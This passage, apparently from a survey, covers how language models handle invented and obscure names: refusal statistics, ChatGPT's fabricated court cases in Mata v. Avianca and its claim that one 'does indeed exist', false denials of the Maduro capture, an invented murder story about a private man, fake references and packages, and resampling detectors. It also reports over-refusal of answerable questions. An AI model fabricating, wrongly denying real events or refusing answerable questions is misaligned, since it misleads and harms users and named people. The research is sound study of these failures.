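| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0 | 52.0 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 83.1 | 0.2 | 22.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8 | 63.6 | −0.1 | 8.7 | 1.6 |

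Judged by the short questions, Llama 3.1 8B's low fabrication rate is mostly general caution. It attempted 17% of the questions about real things and described 13% of the invented ones, so whether a thing existed made little difference. GPT-4o fabricated three times as often but attempted 96% of the questions about real things, so the gap between its two rates was much wider. Llama 3.3 70B described more invented things than Llama 3.1 70B but was better at separating them from real ones.

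These values of *d′* are only illustrative, because the questions about real items differ from the prompts about invented ones. A short question asks for one detail, which a model may not know even if it can describe the subject. The long questions are closer in form to the prompts about invented names, which ask for any information at all. But Bang and colleagues took them only from the more prominent half of their Wikipedia pages, which makes the long questions easier.

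Llama 3.1 8B has a *d′* of 0.2 with the short questions and 1.9 with the long ones, so the claim that it can barely tell real species from invented ones depends on using the short questions. GPT-4o, the 405B model and the 8B model rank in the same order with both. A fairer test would ask for information about real species as obscure as the invented ones seem to be.

Jung and Gonen came closer to this by asking the same kinds of question about invented names and roughly 2,000 common terms and entities. Most of their eight models abstained much more often on the invented names. But the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

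Some of the abstentions on common concepts were probably correct, since many such concepts have no date or place of origin. The judge's published instructions also describe the question as being about a term that does not exist. If Jung and Gonen used the same wording for real concepts, it may have influenced the labels.

### Whether the model could have answered

Declining is a mistake only if the model would have given a good answer. One way to estimate how often Llama 3.1 8B makes this mistake is to compare it with Mistral 7B, a model of similar size that attempted 92% of Bang and colleagues' short questions. Of all the questions, Mistral got 17% right and 75% wrong, while Llama got 9% right and 8% wrong. If the two models have about the same knowledge, then by declining more often Llama missed about 9 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 67 wrong ones. So even a model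 that is poor at separating real things from invented ones can be right to decline in most of the cases where it does.

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on real entities drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as the occupation, birthplace and children of Robin Williams. An automatic filter first removed abstentions, then checked that each remaining reply was about the right entity by comparing it with a description of that entity. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

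| Model | Declined (%) | Failed to match the entity (%) | Matched the entity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4 | 21.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7 | 3.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 7.4 | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 6.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 13.9 | 84.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 55.9 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 58.7 | 38.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B matched the entity equally often, but Llama declined many more questions and gave about half as many mismatched descriptions. Declining more often seems to have lost it almost no matching descriptions here. By contrast, GPT-5 mini gave about 18 fewer mismatched descriptions per hundred questions than GPT-4.1 mini, but also about 32 fewer matching ones. If GPT-5 mini contains at least as much knowledge as GPT-4.1 mini, most of its extra abstentions were on things it could have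 described, though perhaps not accurately in every detail.

The filter agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, GPT-OSS 20B declined more than half of these questions about real things, and on Jung and Gonen's test it described more than half of the invented terms when asked what they meant. The questions and possibly the reasoning settings differed between the two tests, but a model can evidently have both problems.

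Robertson and colleagues gave one point for an abstention and up to three for a full answer, so a model that always abstained would have scored about 33%. Six of the 25 models scored lower, including Qwen 2.5 72B at 24%.

#### Measuring whether refusals track ignorance

Comparing two models requires an assumption about how much each one knows. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this assumption by asking the same model twice to measure what they call knowledge-aware refusal. The model may decline questions in the first pass. In the second, it receives only the questions it declined and is told to answer them.

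Each question is scored on whether the model declined it and whether the model's answer, volunteered or forced, was wrong. The Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability of declining a question and the probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

A single run does not show these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues infer the correlation. They assume that every question has a hidden score for refusal and another for error, that the two scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the model declines or errs when the relevant score passes a threshold. The overall refusal and error rates fix the thresholds. They then find the correlation *ρ* between the scores that best fits the observed counts and convert it to a rank correlation:

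Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

Suppose a model declines 300 of 600 questions and would get 300 of the 600 wrong. If 200 of the wrong answers are among the questions it declined, it declines 100 questions it would have answered correctly and answers 100 others wrongly. Its *ρ* is then 0.5 and its index is about 0.48. Pan and colleagues also found an average index of 0.48 for five models on short Wikipedia questions of the kind Bang and colleagues use. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest, 0.36, and Qwen 2.5 72B the highest, 0.54.

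Prompts that made models more or less cautious changed their refusal rates considerably but had little effect on the index. Across four such prompts and five models, the index varied by an average of 9% of its mean, compared with 39% for the refusal rate. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose index varied by 23%. This suggests that telling a model to be careful mostly changes how readily it declines, without making it much better at choosing which questions to decline.

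Of the 16 models tested, the Claude models scored highest on SimpleQA. The Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than expected from their accuracy. Model size did not predict scores well. The differences between companies are less certain than the stability across prompts, because the rankings changed considerably between datasets. Agreement between the rankings from eight test settings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random rankings would score 0.25.

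Testers cannot calculate the index from invented names alone, because every description a model is forced to give of them is wrong, so the names do not differ in difficulty. Pan and colleagues had the same problem with questions whose answers were missing from a supplied document. They mixed these with an equal number of answerable questions, and the average index for the five models fell to 0.32. Testers could mix invented and real names in the same way.

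### Denials of obscure things

None of these tests reports how often models say that something real does not exist. All of Bang and colleagues' questions about Wikipedia are valid, so they do not count a reply that tries to correct the question as a refusal. A reply such as "there is no such album" would count as a wrong answer, along with wrong names and dates. Jung and Gonen's judge would count the same reply as an abstention, because it treats pointing out a problem with the question as abstaining. Robertson and colleagues define abstention as refusing, deflecting or admitting that one does not recognize the entity, so a denial could easily be mistaken for an abstention and earn a point.

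The best available figure comes from Che and Li's experiments, described in the previous section. Before any steering, Gemma 2 2B rejected the entity or the question's premise in about 11% of its replies. Most of these replies were probably false denials, though some may have challenged another part of the question. Gemma 2 2B is a small model from 2024, so the rate for current models could be very different.

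A separate label for denials would be easy to add to any of these tests. It would matter most for private individuals, small businesses and little-known books, because users may not be able to check quickly whether they exist.

### Denials of recent events

In January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that within hours of the capture, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and added, "The United States has not invaded Venezuela, and Nicolás Maduro has not been captured."

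Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that WIRED tested had training data up to September 2024. It could search the web but apparently did not do so for this question. When the Tow Center asked the same question on January 5, two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The Tow Center argues that the first failure came from a bad decision about when to search rather than from old training data. The two tests do not fully establish this, because there was far more news to find by January 5 and the two accounts may have had different settings. But a search on the first day would probably have prevented the denial, since the raid was already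 major news.

Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, made a similar mistake. It answered that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". A company spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system gave the question fewer resources and may have answered from old data.

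CJR is too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate on the grounds that it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". Perplexity also stated, without giving a date, that no invasion had led to his capture.

Such denials can persist after the user objects. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog Howling Infinite, describes a user trying to convince ChatGPT that Maduro had fallen, but ChatGPT repeated that the user was wrong. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the opposite of sycophancy, because the model rejected a true belief that the user had stated plainly.

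The denials about Maduro are worse than merely outdated answers. Text from 2024 supports the claim that he was president then, but it contains no evidence about January 2026 and does not show that the user had fallen for misinformation.

### When "it does not exist" is justified

When a model doesn't recognize a name, that is enough to justify answering "I don't know of it." The answer "It does not exist" is a claim about the world, not just about the model, so it also requires reason to think the model would have recognized the thing if it were real.

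A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of names users ask about that are real, and *k* the share of real things of that kind that the model would recognize. If the model never mistakenly recognizes an invented name, the probability that an unrecognized name is nonexistent is

(1 − *e*)/(1 − *ek*).

Suppose nine out of ten names a model is asked about are real. If the model would recognize only a fifth of real minor painters, a painter it doesn't recognize has about a 12% chance of being invented. Denying that the painter existed would usually be wrong, while "I don't recognize that painter" would always be true. If the model would recognize 99.9% of real US presidents, a president it doesn't recognize has about a 99% chance of being invented. The model can't recognize any events from after its training data ended, so failing to recognize one leaves the chance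 that it was invented at 10%.

The list of US presidents is closed, meaning that it is short, public and complete. A model that has learned the whole list can check a name against every entry, so it can reasonably answer that there has never been a President Thomas Whitfield. Answering only that it has no information about him would be too weak and might leave the user thinking he was a real but obscure president. The same applies to an invented chemical element or a thirteenth month of the Gregorian calendar.

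Whether a model is right to deny that someone was a U.S. president can depend on what the list of presidents covers. John Hanson was president of the Congress under the Articles of Confederation in 1781, and some writers call him the first president of the United States. The usual list starts with George Washington and omits Hanson. A model would be correct to reply that no one called Hanson has held the office created by the Constitution, but replying that there was never a President Hanson could mislead someone who had read about him. Nicknames and alternative spellings can cause similar mistakes.

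The list is also complete only up to a date. A model whose training data end before an election cannot rule out a president who took office afterward. It can accurately answer that nobody by the name in question had been president by the time its data ended.

Some events are not on any list but would have been written about so widely that a lack of coverage suggests they didn't happen. If a user mentions an American invasion of Venezuela in 2015, a model trained on text up to 2024 can safely deny it, because thousands of articles would have described it. The same reasoning may have led ChatGPT to deny the raid in 2026. An event that large would certainly have been in the training data if it had happened before the cutoff, but the raid happened afterward, so the data could not contain it. A model also can't rule out a village fair in 2015 this way, since the fair could easily have taken place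 without anyone writing about it online.

A test of this judgment would need invented and real items from both closed lists and open categories. The model should deny that an invented president existed, but for an invented village councillor it should say only that it does not recognize the name. Real but obscure councillors would show whether the model had simply learned to deny unfamiliar names. When a model declines, Robertson and colleagues recommend that it tell the user where to find reliable information, which for a councillor might be the council's website.

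## Invented biographies, papers, court cases and software

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher invents a name and the model supplies details about it. In ordinary use, the model often invents the name as well. For example, when a student asks for five papers on a subject, a model can reply with the title, authors and page numbers of a paper that nobody wrote.

A model can reply that it doesn't recognize an unfamiliar name, but if a user asks for five papers and it can recall only two, it has to stop at two to avoid inventing the rest. The user is also less likely to notice a name that the model invented, because the question contained no mistake.

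People may then ask about the names a model has invented. A user may ask for more about a case that the model has just cited, or copy the citation into a document where other people find it and look for the case.

### Mata v. Avianca

This happened in a lawsuit in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

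Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. The first told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. Schwartz then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases that did not exist. None of these prompts contains an invented name, but the requests for cases presuppose that supporting cases exist, and the correct reply may have been that there were none.

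Schwartz next asked for the invented cases by name. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes one prompt, "Can you show me the courts opinion in Varghese v China Southern Airlines". ChatGPT gave him what it called a "brief excerpt", and he cited several of the cases in a court filing. When Avianca's lawyers could not find them, the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text of six decisions and submitted what it wrote.

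He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In one sworn statement, he suggested that the reply had misled him before he relied on the case in court. In a later one, he said he asked after Judge Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was invented. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

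We can learn little about the model from the timing, because its answer was wrong either way. The question "Is Varghese a real case" does not assume that the case exists, and most models in Jung and Gonen's test did much better on that kind of question about invented terms. If Schwartz asked it in the same conversation, the earlier text already treated *Varghese* as real, which may have influenced the reply, but a single exchange with a 2023 model is not enough to tell.

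The text of *Varghese* resembles an appeal decision only at a glance. It opens with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to an Anish Varghese whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. The three judges on the panel are real, but one sits on a different court. The docket number belongs to another case. The opinion also cites other nonexistent decisions, including a version of *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* that Mata's lawyers had cited in their own filing. A real Supreme Court case has the same name but concerns a different question.

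Such errors are easy to expose because legal citations are specific. "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of a series of printed reports, and that page falls within a decision by another court. Nearly all published appeal decisions can be looked up this way, so failing to find one at its stated page is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and found nothing. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, which would be a sensible guess about an obscure case but not about one with a page number in the published reports.

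Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whom the fake opinions named as an author. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### Legal questions with false premises

In 2024, Matthew Dahl and colleagues at Yale and Stanford published *Large Legal Fictions*, an early large test of how often language models fabricate legal information. They asked four models about randomly chosen US federal cases. On questions with checkable answers, such as who wrote the opinion, GPT-4 hallucinated least often, in 58% of replies, and Llama 2 most often, in 88%. All four models are now obsolete, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

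Some of the questions had false premises, such as why a justice had dissented from a decision when that justice had not dissented, or in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. As in Hofstadter's question about the Golden Gate Bridge, only the event was invented, but here common sense does not expose the error, because justices often dissent.

The models often accepted the premise and gave a reason or a year. Llama 2 seemed to do better on the invented dissents, but when it rejected the premise, it often did so by falsely denying that the case or the justice had ever existed.

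Varun Magesh and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, then tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the replies. Asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, one tool answered as if she had, although she had joined the majority. Access to real documents evidently does not guarantee that a tool will use them to check a question's assumptions.

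Nobody seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on the false-premise questions. The closest newer evidence for law is SaulLM's poor result on invented legal terms.

### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented material, typically fake citations. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives a slightly later total of 1,600 from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States and 173 from Canada. Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, reports that the public count had passed 2,000 by late October.

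The count is a poor measure of how often models invent cases. It includes only errors that someone noticed and a court dealt with, and it can't be converted to a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

Many AI errors in court filings don't involve a nonexistent case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analyzed 3,609 errors. About 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. LawDistrict also found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, who may have no access to a legal database.

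It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. The database had 574 US cases from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025. But Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The figures are compatible if cases peaked in the first quarter. A fall in decisions could mean that people check their citations more often, or that judges have stopped writing about each incident.

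Some lawyers still check a model's output with the same model, as Schwartz did. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. According to The Straits Times, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. (Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a different kind of check, which the next section covers.)

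Judges have also cited invented law. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order in which a federal court in Mississippi cited a nonexistent appeal decision, quoted invented legislation and relied on statements from people who do not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to another judge. Invented law may do more damage in a court order than in a lawyer's brief, because readers have more reason to trust and cite the order.

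### Papers and books that nobody wrote

Academic references follow a rigid format, and *GhostCite* (2026) argues that this makes them easy for a language model to imitate. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that get details of a real paper wrong, such as its authors or year. It cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, in which 66% were total fabrications.

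The largest count of invented references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They checked the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large bibliographic databases and then Google Scholar. Some references failed to match even before ChatGPT existed, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. This method estimates how many references are invented but cannot establish that any particular one is fake.

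| Collection | Mainly contains | Invented references, August 2025 (% of all references) | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing preprints | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27 | 8,140 |

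An estimated 146,932 invented references appeared in these four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December. Other changes since 2022, such as more citations of very new or informal work, might have contributed to the excess. But the link with AI is fairly well supported, because invented references were more common in fields and papers whose wording suggested AI-assisted writing.

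The percentages are far lower in published reference lists than in experiments that ask a model for references. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of the references were fabricated. Published lists also contain references that people found themselves, and some authors catch the fabricated ones before they submit.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few suspicious references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1 points. Authors seem to mix a few unchecked suggestions from a model in with real sources, where readers are less likely to notice them.

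Invented references often borrow real names, as the *Varghese* opinion did. The names listed as authors in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record. But the names that did match belonged to people who had published 69% more than authors listed in comparable real references. Readers are probably more likely to believe an unfamiliar title when they recognize the author.

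Journals and preprint sites remove only some of these references. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. The 85% figure could be too high if the unmatched references include real works missing from the databases, because an editor would have no reason to remove those.

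An invented title can begin to look real once it is in print. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. This also weakens their own method, because they accept a title as valid if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing it. An invented title that enough authors have copied would therefore pass as real, and the estimate may miss more invented titles as they spread.

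People copied references without reading them long before language models existed. *GhostCite* cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that a substantial fraction of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists. An invented reference can be copied the same way, but unlike a misprinted one, it has no real paper behind it.

#### Requests to libraries and archives

Librarians and archivists get requests for sources that language models have invented. In 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that AI chatbots may invent references to its archives and make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated that ChatGPT had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email, some of which cited records or publications that do not exist.

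Invented archival records are harder to rule out than invented court decisions, because anyone with access can look up a case citation, but an archive may hold boxes that nobody has catalogued in detail. An archivist who can't find a document may have to search further before saying that it never existed, and a researcher may suspect that the archive has lost or withheld it.

Newspapers have spread invented books as well. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had prepared using AI. Only five of its 15 titles were real. The list attributed one of the invented books, *Tidewater Dreams*, to the novelist Isabel Allende. A reader who asked a chatbot to summarize it would have been asking a question that presupposed the book existed, with a real author's name and a newspaper listing to make it credible.

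Most studies of references ask a model to supply titles, and few seem to give it an invented title and ask for a summary. The unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues collected could provide realistic invented titles, since models presumably wrote many of them and authors found them convincing enough to cite. A tester would first have to remove the real works that the databases missed, and add equally obscure real papers as a control.

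### Private people

Language models can invent details about a private person much as they do about a person who doesn't exist. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom nobody had ever accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The privacy organization noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, noting that the invented story contained correct details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and noyb reported that it no longer called him a murderer.

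Holmen exists, but a model with little or no text about him has few facts to constrain its answer. His name suggests a Norwegian man, and the question "Who is...?" suggests someone known for something, since texts that introduce a person this way are usually about such people. If the model answers, it has to supply a reason for him to be known, and ordinary people often appear in the news because of a crime or an accident. This explanation is conjecture, but it would account for a bland question producing such a serious accusation.

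The correct details may have been lucky guesses, or they may have come from text about Holmen in the training data. If they came from text, his name was partly familiar to the model, and Anthropic expects its models to fabricate when a name is partly familiar. Either way, the correct details made the story more dangerous, because someone who knew Holmen slightly could have checked the town and the children, found them right and believed the rest.

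*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested many models on one little-known person, its author. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in the reply. He knows of nobody else with his name, so those statements could not have been true facts about a namesake. Because he was the subject, he could also check details that no public source would settle.

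The abstract gives the number of models as 29, but the results table lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine. GPT-OSS 20B made the most, with at least ten.

Most of the errors were plausible details for a researcher's biography. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others gave him awards he had not won or placed him in research groups with invented names and suitable acronyms. They also credited him with real software that other people had written. Someone who knew only that he was a computer scientist would have had little reason to doubt any of this.

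The error counts partly reflect how much each model wrote. GPT-5 nano, which made no errors, gave the shortest reply, and GPT-OSS 20B gave the longest, at about eight times the length. A count of true statements would distinguish models that gave accurate information about him from those that merely said little. The ranking is also based on one reply per model about one person, so the difference between GPT-5.1 and its neighbors may be due to chance.

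Monperrus suggests that the test represents questions about average individuals. That seems optimistic, because a researcher has many papers and web pages, while most people have a much smaller public record. The models that made no errors about Monperrus might still invent details about someone like Holmen.

Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognized figure named Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts this as correct, since he is not famous, but notes that the reply gave no biography. Without the words "widely recognized", the reply would have been a false denial of his existence.

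### Software packages

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A model that writes code can name a package that nobody has published. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues examined 576,000 samples of generated code and found that at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models did not exist.

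In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied how models respond when the user supplies the invented name. Their benchmark has 270 requests that a model should not carry out as written. Many name plausible but nonexistent packages, standard functions or other software features. Others describe tasks that are impossible in principle, such as writing a program that contradicts a mathematical theorem. Seventeen open models answered every request once. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

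The table shows how often models of different sizes produced code or claims with no real basis.

| Model size | Tasks impossible in principle (%) | Plausible nonexistent software (%) | npm and Rust packages only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80B or more (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 |

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks but only somewhat better at recognizing nonexistent software, where the trend with size was not statistically significant. This is probably because models can learn a theorem from textbooks and apply it to many impossible requests, but they can't use a general rule to work out that nobody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". Sixteen of the 17 models treated that package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, gave a command to install it, listed its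 options and added a security tip.

MiniMax-M3 was the only model that did substantially better on nonexistent software, with a rate of 31%. But it failed to finish its reasoning on 28 of the 361 prompts in the full test, including eight ordinary tasks, so some users would have received no answer.

The requests assumed that the software existed, and GPT-OSS 20B again handled such an assumption badly, answering 79% of the requests for nonexistent software as if it were real. The tone of a request may also matter. Requests for an example for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 44% for casual questions. However, each request appeared in only one style, so differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap.

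Dasu and colleagues also included misspelled names of real packages, which most tests with invented names leave out. Models went wrong on 14% of these, compared with 94% of the invented npm packages. A model can often work out what the user meant when the name is close to a real one. This helps with ordinary typing errors, but not when the user got an invented name from another chatbot.

General caution can't explain the models' successes, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests they could have fulfilled. But the real packages in those requests had to be suitable replacements for the invented ones, so many were probably well known. A model might recognize the well-known packages and still reject an obscure one that exists. Because anyone can add a package to npm at any time, the best reply to an unfamiliar name is usually to suggest checking the registry.

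Checking the registry automatically would catch many of these errors, but not all. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent software, the code used only real components and the model attached the invented name to it. An invented name can also match an unrelated package. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files, but the real package of that name is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

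Spracklen and colleagues found that models often repeat the same nonexistent package names, so an attacker can register one for a malicious package and wait for developers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A hoax paper posted online exploits a similar weakness, but installing a malicious package may also run the attacker's code. Once the attacker has registered the name, checking whether the package exists will not reveal the problem.

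## Detecting invented details by resampling and self-checking

Someone who can't look a detail up can check it by asking the model again. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. A model that has learned a date gives it nearly every time, because that date has a high probability. Otherwise, the probability is spread over many plausible dates, and repeated runs tend to produce different ones.

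Several detection methods use this difference. They need random sampling, because at temperature zero an invented answer repeats as reliably as a remembered one. Most set the temperature to 1, so the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it.

Varying answers suggest that the model doesn't know the detail, not that the person, event or source doesn't exist. For example, a model can give varying answers about Kalai's birthday even though Kalai is a real person.

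### Asking a model about its own references

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on titles that models had invented. The researchers asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and Llama 2 13B, the worst of the six, invented 76.7%.

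They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. A direct query asks whether the reference exists:

1. Ask the model whether there is a paper with this title.
2. Repeat the question ten times.
3. Use the share of "yes" answers as the score.

An indirect query asks for something that a model familiar with the paper should know:

1. Ask who wrote the paper, in three separate sessions.
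2. Have the same model estimate how much the lists of authors overlap, from 0 to 100%.
3. Average the estimates, counting any reply without a list of authors as zero overlap.

The indirect method borrows from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately with open questions. Two witnesses can easily both say "yes" to a leading question, but they are unlikely to invent the same description.

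For GPT-4, direct and indirect queries were about equally good at separating real titles from invented ones, with an AUC of 0.887 for the simplest direct query and 0.878 for the indirect one. Indirect queries did better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Combining the two worked best for every model, but even that worked poorly for the smallest Llama.

### Comparing whole passages

A biography contains many facts, so one question is not enough to check it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares whole passages instead. The model writes one passage at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1, all from the same prompt. The most accurate version then asks a language model whether each of the 20 passages supports each sentence of the first passage. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The average is the sentence's inconsistency score.

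The other four versions replace the yes-or-no question with a measure of sentence similarity, a multiple-choice quiz, a count of rare words, or a small model trained to spot contradictions. The contradiction model did nearly as well as the yes-or-no question and needs much less computation.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people with long Wikipedia articles. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The test score is the average percentage of flagged sentences that contain errors, measured as the detector flags more sentences, so random flagging scores about 73. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5.

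These results are dated, and the choice of subjects favored the method. Manakul and colleagues excluded very obscure topics, where a model's answers about a real person might vary as much as its answers about an invented one.

### Semantic entropy

Ten answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before they measure disagreement:

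1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over them.

In the simplest version, each cluster's probability is just its share of the answers. If *p*ᵢ is the share in cluster *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a user asks about a minor painter, "When was she born?" Four of the ten answers give 1871, three give 1874, two give 1868 and one gives 1880. The entropy is

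−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If nine answers give 1871 and one gives 1874, the entropy is only 0.33. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The user, or the software, still has to choose a threshold above which to distrust the answer.

The result depends on which answers are counted as having the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, to which some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer. In the painter example, if two of the nine matching dates gave only the year and the other seven gave the full date, the clusters would be 7, 2 and 1, and the entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.80 with no new disagreement.

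Abstentions cause a different problem for invented names. If a model replies nine times that it doesn't recognize the painter and once that she was born in 1871, the entropy is again 0.33. The score is low because the model usually abstains, but the user may have received the one invented date. A detector should handle abstentions separately, as Agrawal and colleagues did by giving them zero overlap.

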